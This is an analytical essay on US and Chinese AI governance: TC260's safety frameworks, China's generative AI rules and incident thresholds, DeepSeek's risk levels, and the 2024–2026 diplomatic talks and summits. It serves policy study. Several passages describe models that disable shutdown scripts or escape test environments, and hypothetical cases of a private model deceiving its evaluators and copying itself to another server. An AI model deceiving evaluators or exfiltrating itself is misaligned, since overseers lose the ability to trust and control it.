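TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to the framework's introduction. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes TC260's job as turning top-level policy into instructions that industry can follow.

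The largest advance in grading came with version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, though TC260 was tentative about it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the document as "exploring risk grading methods". A 2024 article on graded AI governance, *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, had found that China had the idea of grading but no concrete legal rules for it.

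Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that AI models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said Version 3.0 treats agents and robots separately because what an agent does on a computer can now affect the physical world.

### When binding law begins to apply

The framework can influence regulators although it is not law. Wen calls it a ruler that officials can use to measure a company's conduct. A developer that ignores it may find it harder to persuade an inspector that its precautions were adequate.

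The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *人工智能的法律探究* (2024). Some services must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. After launch, providers must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

The Interim Measures apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's training compute or test results. A chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. That is less than a thousandth of Biden's threshold, but the measures apply as soon as a company offers the chatbot to the public. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP falls outside them while the company uses it only internally, because Article 2 exempts organizations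 that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

This approach is practical because officials can see which services are on the market and hold an identifiable company responsible, without having to measure intelligence or predict which abilities will be dangerous. Zhao notes that regulators can also inspect a public service's training data, data labeling and algorithms, even if the training took place long before the launch.

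That inspection may come too late for a model used only inside its developer. Suppose a company in Hangzhou uses a private model to write training code for its successor and releases nothing for eight months. In that time, the private model deceives its evaluators and copies itself to a server in another city. Both behaviors are among the dangers in TC260's framework, but the Interim Measures would not require the company to report them to anyone. Other laws could apply if the model damaged somebody else's network. If the successor later became a public chatbot, officials could examine how the company had trained it, but only after the private model had written the training code and copied itself.

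TC260's factors would not reliably solve this problem even if they became law. The Hangzhou model has no public application and only a few dozen users, so it could score low on scenario and scale while scoring very high on intelligence. Some Chinese specialists see a need for a different approach. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, argues that supervision may have to cover the development process if AI systems increasingly help build their successors, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

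Open-weight models create another gap because, as Zhao explains, publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. If a developer posts a model and a thousand companies build chatbots with it, each company may have duties as a provider while the developer has none. The developer can also do little to withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. This matters a great deal in China, where many leading companies publish their weights.

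Chinese regulators are now writing rules specifically for agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and that users should keep the final decision. In July TC260 published a practice guide on using agents, and in September it requested comments on another on building them, but both guides are voluntary.

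China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would have more force than the guidance in TC260's appendix. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first in the world. If it required human approval for particular operations, TC260's guidance would become an enforceable threshold, although still one based on an agent's actions.

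### Numerical grades for incidents

China already uses numerical thresholds for cybersecurity incidents, and they can cover harm caused by AI. The Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, divide incidents into four grades, and network operators must report those in the top three. A leak of personal data reaches the lowest reportable grade when it affects one million people and the highest when it affects 100 million. For direct economic loss, the thresholds are 5 million and 100 million yuan. Ordinary companies generally have four hours to report.

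The rules define incidents by their harm to networks, data and services, with causes that include attacks, software faults and human error, so they do not need a separate category for AI. In the earlier example of an American AI agent that copies patient files from a hospital in Chongqing, the theft would be reportable if it exposed the data of 1.2 million people. A theft affecting 300,000 people would not reach the threshold for personal data, although it might still qualify on other grounds, such as the cost of the damage.

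These incident triggers have two weaknesses when applied to the dangers in TC260's framework. The hospital must report because its network suffered the harm, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Reporting also depends on damage, so the rules are poor at catching near misses. If an agent escaped its test environment and reached the hospital's login page before engineers stopped it, the escape would reveal a serious danger but cause no reportable loss.

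### Red and yellow lines outside government

The nearest Chinese counterpart to Western capability thresholds is in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in 2025. The framework is not government policy, and developers have no legal duty to follow it.

The two organizations use red lines for outcomes that society should not accept and yellow lines as early warnings. To draw a yellow line, developers describe a specific way the unacceptable outcome could happen. They consider where people would use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

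If the red line is an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, the yellow line might be a model that can guide an amateur through the hardest laboratory steps and is offered to anonymous users without effective safeguards. A developer could test the model on those steps and then check who would have access to it. The same capability would be less worrying if only a few approved researchers could use the model.

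The lines divide models into three zones. Green-zone models can go into routine use with continued monitoring. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For red-zone models, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The zones therefore fix the response to each result in advance, which TC260's general principle of matching measures to grades does not do.

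Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against these lines in 2025. It found none in the red zone but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The results apply only to models of that year, but they show that Chinese researchers can run a threshold system that covers biological misuse.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has since published its own version, a risk policy that sets three levels by comparing each new model with its competitors, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

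| Level | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek must do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | Analyze red lines, reduce risks and get explicit approval; test without safeguards before publishing weights |
| L3 | At least equal to the world's best | Analyze red lines; keep the weights private unless it can show an adequate margin of safety |

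Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model likewise disregarded safeguards.

DeepSeek's levels depend on how competing models score, so a model can drop to a lower level without becoming safer. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 70 on a hacking test when the best open-weight competitor scores 60 and the best model in the world scores 85. The DeepSeek model is at L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and DeepSeek may publish its weights without the extra checks.

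DeepSeek could reasonably argue that a single release would then add little danger, because criminals could already download the stronger model. But if every developer followed the same rule, each new open-weight model would relax the conditions for the next one, and hacking ability could spread gradually without any company having to ask whether 75 was already too high.

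## What had the two governments signed or discussed before their 2026 summits?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the dangers of AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, and published no joint text afterwards. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government also joined international declarations on AI. The only one that includes a promise to set risk thresholds is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which China did not sign.

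### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, but their governments described the purpose of the talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of "advanced AI systems" and improve safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), lists the talks under "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on illegal drugs, and does not mention risk. In the same readout, Xi complained that US export controls hurt China's legitimate interests and deprived its people of their right to development.

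In January 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Bangkok. They made progress on starting the talks that spring, Magnier reports in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

A senior US official told reporters that the American side would focus in Geneva on "how both sides define risk and safety", The Washington Post reported. US officials also planned to explain the safety tests that the United States required of AI products, according to a preview in SecurityWeek. Executive Order 14110 was in force at the time, so the delegation had a written definition of a dangerous model and a compute threshold to describe.

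The same officials did not expect a joint statement (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). They also ruled out joint research and told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (quoted in Nextgov, 2024, *US, China to meet on AI risks*). Those policies include the export controls that Xi had complained about at Woodside.

China announced a wider agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that both sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include export controls.

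### Who was in the room

Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. The rest of the delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting for China, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the cyberspace regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

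Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the poor result partly on a mismatch between the delegations. He says Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

The list of ministries only partly supports him. A diplomat who handles relations with America led the Chinese side, but the delegation also included the Cyberspace Administration, China's AI regulator, whose officials could have discussed how China grades AI risk. The list doesn't show how senior those officials were or whether they spoke. On the American side, the Commerce Department was responsible for both AI testing and export controls, so a Chinese official who wanted to complain about chips could do so to the relevant department.

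### What each government published afterwards

The White House gave the US account of the talks in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China published its account on a Foreign Ministry social media channel and, in English, on the government's website as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
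|---|---|---|
| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Main topic | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and other concerns |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression on China" in AI |
| Where rules should come from | A growing global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN as the main channel |
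| Shared conclusion | None on the dangers of AI | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Threshold | None | None |

Both governments mention risk, but neither names a dangerous capability. The US complaint is about what China does with AI, not how powerful its models are. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) notes that Watson did not elaborate. She could have meant surveillance, hacking or propaganda, all of which a country can do with models far below any threshold discussed so far.

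The only finding the Chinese readout attributes to both sides is that AI has opportunities and risks. That is too general to show whether they agreed on a single example of either.

### What participants later said

The Los Angeles Times published a much blunter account two years later, just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, based on four people who attended the talks. They recalled that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as largely theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

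The newspaper doesn't identify the four people or give their nationality, but the story is about American disappointment, and the former officials it names are American. Their account of the export controls discussion is easy to believe because China's readout confirms that its delegation protested against US restrictions. The readout doesn't confirm the part about runaway AI, but this proves little either way, because diplomats seldom publish that they found the other side's main worry far-fetched.

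Beijing presented export controls as a legitimate part of the meeting. The agenda included each side's own concerns, and an American official had also told Nextgov that the talks were a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". China had argued since its 2023 Initiative that technological monopolies and coercive measures were problems for AI governance. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the state-backed Global Times, cites experts who considered China open to cooperation and blamed "US hegemony" for undermining it. The two sides may therefore have remembered the discussion of export controls differently, the United States as a diversion and China as the main business.

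Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for China's attitude. He said Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they found talk of misaligned AI and loss of control "a bit abstract", because Chinese companies were putting AI to practical use instead of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can.

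These explanations imply different responses to a proposed threshold. If the United States had proposed in Geneva that both countries hold back any model able to copy itself to outside servers, officials who thought the danger was abstract might have changed their minds after seeing a model do it in a test. Officials who suspected a trap would have asked which country was closer to building such a model. In 2024 that was probably the United States, but they could still have worried that the rule would stop China from catching up.

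Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested as they seemed. He told the newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China is behind because of a shortage of computing power, not a strategic choice. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have understood the danger well and played it down for other reasons.

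Evidence since 2024 has weakened the claim that China finds extreme risks too abstract. TC260's latest framework describes models that disable their shutdown scripts and break out of test environments. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. But the suspicion of a trap remains. In September 2026, Global Times described an American call for slower development as an attempt to hold China back.

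Sullivan's own essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), gives a more favorable account of the Geneva talks. He concedes that they produced no significant results but writes that both sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work", which he does not name. The delegations may have compared specific dangers in more detail than either readout suggests, although agreeing that a subject needs more work falls far short of agreeing on a threshold.

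In August 2024, Sullivan and Wang agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. They set no date, and Biden left office less than five months later. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

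### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint document, but the two governments published separate readouts that both contain these words, which is better evidence of agreement than either readout alone.

The Chinese government published two accounts on 17 November, and state media published a third. Like the White House readout, all three include the nuclear commitment, but only one also covers the general risks of AI and its military use.

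| Text | Nuclear weapons | Risks of AI in general | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) | Human control over the decision to use them | Address the risks and improve safety | Develop it prudently and responsibly |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) | The same | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
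| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) | The same | Deal with the risks and make AI safer | Take a prudent and responsible attitude |
| Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) | Human control, "instead of AI" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

China's main readout omits the passages on AI risk and military AI, but the overview that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson published less than four hours later includes both. The omission therefore looks like editing, not disagreement. Comparing only one readout from each side can be misleading.

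The nuclear sentence covers less than it may seem to. Suppose an AI system watching radar data reports that missiles are approaching and recommends a launch, and a president with six minutes to decide follows the advice. The sentence allows this because a human made the decision, even though the president had no time to check whether the system was right. The Los Angeles Times describes the leaders as having agreed to keep AI out of nuclear "command and control". That would rule out such a system, but none of the four texts contains that commitment.

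### Why the nuclear line was easier to agree on

Because the nuclear statement is a ban and not a threshold, neither government had to measure a model, choose a number or reveal what its companies could build. It also did not limit anyone's AI development, so it gave Chinese officials less reason to suspect the kind of trap Sullivan described.

The two governments also gave up little militarily by making this commitment. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The United States had already made the same commitment alone in 2022. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, recounts that an American official urged China to match it shortly before the Geneva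 talks. RSIS recommended making the subject a priority in later talks.

Even so, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. In his essay, Sullivan attributes the delay to Chinese scepticism about American proposals to reduce risk, and to Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Agreeing would visibly separate China's position from Russia's. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also describes months of reported resistance.

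A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had recently refused to endorse a similar promise at a conference in Seoul (not the AI summit held there in May). Asked what had changed, Sullivan answered only that the two sides had not reached the agreement at Woodside and now had. China may have been more willing to make the promise directly to Washington than in a text with many signatories, but neither government has confirmed this.

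Sullivan defended starting with something simple, saying "you need to start somewhere". The statement showed that the two governments could agree on wording about AI and danger, and in 2026 they returned to the subject of human involvement in military decisions. But it is weak evidence that they could agree on a capability threshold. A ban on handing nuclear decisions to AI requires both states to keep doing what they say they already do. A threshold for hacking ability could require one of them to delay a valuable product, and each would want to know whether the other was complying. Sullivan writes that discerning everything an algorithm can do is much harder than counting missiles.

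### What they signed with other countries

The United States and China have more often appeared together in texts that many governments accepted.

| Text | United States | China | What it contains on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Areas of danger, but no threshold |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it | Nothing |
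| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Joined | Did not join | A promise to identify thresholds |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored it | Proposed it | Nothing |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not join | Joined | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | Nothing |

The Bletchley Declaration, from a summit in Britain two weeks before the Woodside meeting, is the most useful text that both governments accepted. The risks it covers include cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. It also recognizes that harm can come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. China therefore accepted a text linking advanced AI to biotechnology almost three years before its Foreign Ministry avoided Bloomberg's question about biological weapons. The declaration does not specify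 how much help with a weapon, or how much loss of control, would require a government to act.

The two UN resolutions show the limits of cooperation more clearly. The American one aims to make AI safe and trustworthy so that it can serve sustainable development, and it excludes military uses. The Chinese one aims to help developing countries get the skills and technology to benefit from AI. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both Lima readouts mention this as an achievement. Co-sponsoring was relatively easy because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and neither text contained a request to restrict a model.

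The Seoul statement, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2024, eight days after the Geneva talks, went further. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* summarises it as saying that countries would identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be "unacceptable without safeguards". The statement itself uses the word "severe", which is milder because a government can call a risk severe and still accept it.

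The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists helping people build biological and chemical weapons as an example of what the thresholds should cover. The ministers also named a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Both dangers are in the definition from Biden's 2023 order, but the Seoul statement, unlike the order, has no compute threshold. It treats safeguards and the setting in which people use a model as relevant to the risk, so it is closer to Chinese risk grading than the American definition was.

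The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the United States but not China in its opening list of countries. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so China's absence cannot be explained simply by calling it a meeting of American allies. China is also absent from the previous day's leaders' declaration, but this is less surprising because that text names only ten countries and the European Union (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

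China's missing signature is also poor evidence of why it stayed away. China might have objected to thresholds, to the particular dangers listed, or to Western governments leading the work outside the UN. The last reason cannot be the whole explanation, since China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, which also came from outside the UN. Still, China has not accepted the Seoul promise, so American negotiators cannot treat it as common ground.

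The promise also lost most of its American support. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. China signed it, which was easy because it was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI and set no thresholds. A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a general text based on voluntary cooperation.

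### What a dangerous model would have triggered

None of these texts would have helped much if a dangerous model had appeared just before the 2026 summits. Suppose that in April 2026 an American company found that its new model could break into thirteen of the twenty practice networks in the earlier example, and had copied itself to a server in Shenzhen during the test. The Bletchley Declaration would have supported treating this as serious, but it would not have required the United States to tell China. The Lima statement would not have applied, because the model had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Under the Seoul statement, governments were supposed to decide in advance when such abilities became too dangerous, but China had made no such promise.

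The readouts also don't show that the two sides ever negotiated a threshold. The Americans may well have described their compute threshold in Geneva, since they planned to explain their required safety tests and the order then in force relied on that number. Neither government has recorded that China responded to it or proposed a different number. There is no public sign that the delegations discussed a passing score for a hacking or biology test.

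The two governments came closer to discussing what kind of AI incident should trigger contact between them. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside about creating an emergency channel for AI, which the newspaper likens to a "red phone". Such a channel needs some shared idea of which events justify a call. The Woodside and Geneva readouts don't mention the channel. Officials told the newspaper that quiet discussions about reviving the idea began before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments.

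## What did the 2026 summits and the new dialogue settle?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments now have a dialogue on AI and have announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither has published a definition of a dangerous model or of an incident serious enough to report. The most far-reaching commitment, that people must take part in military decisions, appears so far only in American statements.

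### Beijing: an agreement to talk

The summit of 13–15 May produced a promise to hold talks but very little about their content. In answer to a question at his daily briefing on 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the leaders' exchanges on AI constructive and confirmed that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

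Guo described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not name any dangers, which makes his answer vaguer than China's 2023 Initiative. He also gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

It was not yet clear who would run the talks for China. The Treasury had taken charge on the American side, but diplomats made China's announcement, and a diplomat had chaired the 2024 Geneva meeting for China. By September, Beijing had put its trade negotiators in charge.

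### Washington: one dialogue with two names

The first AI session took place before the leaders met, on the weekend of 19–20 September, alongside the eighth round of US–China trade consultations in the United States. Bessent chaired it with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade talks with Washington, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. Xinhua called the weekend's exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), carried by China Daily.

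Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) is based on a fuller account that Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong gave on 24 September. The spokesman reported "multiple points of consensus" on economic matters such as tariff cuts and a new trade council. He mentioned AI separately, as a first dialogue, and did not claim any consensus on it.

The White House released its fact sheet on the summit late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the passages on AI. The Chinese magazine Caixin summarized the same outcomes in Chinese terms alongside an essay by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The table compares the two versions and adds what the Commerce Ministry said.

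| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", by agreement of both sides | Artificial intelligence |
| The talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Their place in government | A dialogue in its own right | First session held under the trade consultation mechanism |
| Their subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
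| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| The next meeting | By November | In November |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two governments agree on the substance, though there is little of it. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters summary that attributes the same points to both sides: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for incidents. They differ in what they call the technology and where they place the talks within their governments.

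### Did China adopt "super intelligence"?

The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports as fact that both leaders agreed to this, but the Chinese wording does not support it. Reuters reported in September that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which is a courtesy that does not commit Beijing to adopting it. Trump later claimed that Xi likes the term, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but Xi still said "artificial intelligence" in November.

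Chinese-language media can report the American term without adopting it. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix put the Chinese words for super intelligence in quotation marks when it covered Bessent's plans for the Shenzhen meeting, as in the headline of ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

The disagreement would matter in a joint text. Engineers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, uses it that way in an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which imagines a system a thousand times smarter than humans.

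Suppose the two governments signed a promise to report "SI incidents" without defining the term, and an ordinary AI agent then copied patient files from the Chongqing hospital in the earlier example. American officials would consider this an SI incident because the US uses the term for all AI. A Chinese official who had learned the engineers' meaning could conclude that the promise applied to something much more advanced. A one-sentence definition would remove the problem, but neither government has published one.

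### The incident channel as announced

Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the channel during the talks before the September summit. Some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The published wording also does not require anyone to use the channel, so no incident triggers a mandatory warning. If an American agent stole the files in Chongqing, US officials would know where to send a warning, but they could withhold it without breaking any commitment either government has announced.

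China and the United States also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The military talks have since moved faster than the AI channel. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defense officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a second group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow.

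Officials will have to decide which of the two channels to use for each incident. If an American naval drone lost contact with its operators and steered toward a Chinese ship, the military channel would be the natural choice. If the drone had gone off course because an AI agent broke into its control system, the incident would belong in both channels. The governments have not explained how they would divide such cases.

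On 28 September China described the new dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). This fits Guo's answer in May, when he mentioned AI's development before its governance. The White House, by contrast, put "risks" before "benefits" in its description of the dialogue.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

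Bessent gave the most detailed American description of the dialogue nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, at a New York dinner for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He then described three kinds of work.

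The first was the incident channel, which would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. That is a narrower category than the "SI incidents" in the September fact sheet. If an agent escaped its test environment and reached the login page of the Chongqing hospital before engineers stopped it, that incident might not count as serious, because nobody was harmed. Bessent did not say whether seriousness depends on the damage done or on what the escape reveals about the model.

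EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the warnings as covering incidents that involve the sender's own models. That makes sense when a company runs its model on its own machines, because its government can ask the company what happened. It works less well for open-weight models. Suppose a criminal in Texas downloads a Chinese model and uses it to shut down a power station in Canada. American police are more likely to know about the attack than anyone in Beijing, even though the model is Chinese.

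Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the new dialogue has come to capability thresholds, because any such threshold depends on tests. But two governments can exchange methods without agreeing on which results should block a release. For example, Chinese officials might adopt an American method for checking that an agent can't leave its test environment, and each country could still release models that the other would have held back.

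Because the US tests of hacking ability are classified, Bessent's colleagues could hardly describe them in detail to Chinese officials. The two sides could more easily exchange methods for testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command, since those reveal less about how to attack a network. Testing "before release" leaves out models that a company uses only internally, such as the private model in Hangzhou that helped build its successor.

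The translation of this point could raise expectations in China. In ifeng's report, Bessent hoped to exchange *guifan* (norms or standards) on testing large models. "Best practices" usually means optional advice, but a Chinese reader of this report might think Washington was offering to discuss common standards, which would be a much larger step.

The third kind of work concerned "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This resembles Xi's statement that AI should always be under human control, and it is equally hard to test. Bessent applied the phrase to AI in general and did not mention weapons.

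China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng, he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and cultural exchange, and for careful management of differences. He did not respond to Bessent's list. China Daily, a state newspaper, responded two days later in its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). It supported dialogue and preventing misuse but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Chinese officials had made the same complaint in Geneva.

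On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips through data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times.

### Shenzhen: guardrails without definitions

After the meeting on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi favored guardrails "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, he answered, "we didn't get into definitions". Leaders' remarks are usually weak evidence, but this one deserves more weight because Trump was presenting the trip as a success and had no reason to play down what the leaders had agreed.

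He used stronger language over the next day. In the Fox News interview where he mentioned "moderate regulations", he added that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he joked that super intelligence "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ, which carried the NPR report, describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. It adds that the administration did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

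"Joint guardrails" could mean a shared rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that can shut down a power grid without human help. It could also mean that each country writes its own rules and tells the other about them. Trump's phrase "work together on reasonable regulations" fits either. The second would be easier to reconcile with his APEC speech against global regulation, and would not require a common threshold.

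| Subject | American remarks | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | The leaders will do "joint guardrails" | Xi calls for closer communication and coordination |
| Human control | People must be involved in military decisions | AI in general must always remain under human control |
| Who holds the view | Both leaders | Xi, addressing both countries |
| Form | Interviews and a press conference | An official summary that state media published |

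In the Xinhua account, as reproduced by Global Times, Trump speaks about good relations and Taiwan but not about AI, so readers learn what Xi wanted but not whether Trump agreed. On the American side, Trump and Bessent described what both leaders wanted but released no text.

English translations of Xi's words also differ. Global Times uses "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua using "security risks". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. In English, a safety rule usually concerns accidents and a security rule concerns attackers, and the Trump administration has been much more willing to act on security. Negotiators could therefore agree on *anquan* in Chinese, then find from the English version that they meant different dangers.

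### The statement on military decisions

Bessent made the military claim on CNBC on 20 November and called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times. He worded the claim three ways during the interview, and each wording permits different uses of AI.

In one hypothetical case, a ship's defense system shoots down an incoming missile before any sailor can react. In a second, a drone finds and destroys a single truck without human approval. In a third, a general approves a bombing campaign and lets software choose 500 targets, which nobody reviews.

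| Bessent's wording | Ship's defense | Drone and truck | Campaign with 500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

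The first wording is so broad that it would rule out defensive systems that have to fire within seconds, which Bessent probably did not intend. The third is so narrow that one signature at the start of a war could satisfy it. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but the wordings differ too much to tell from the interview what the leaders agreed.

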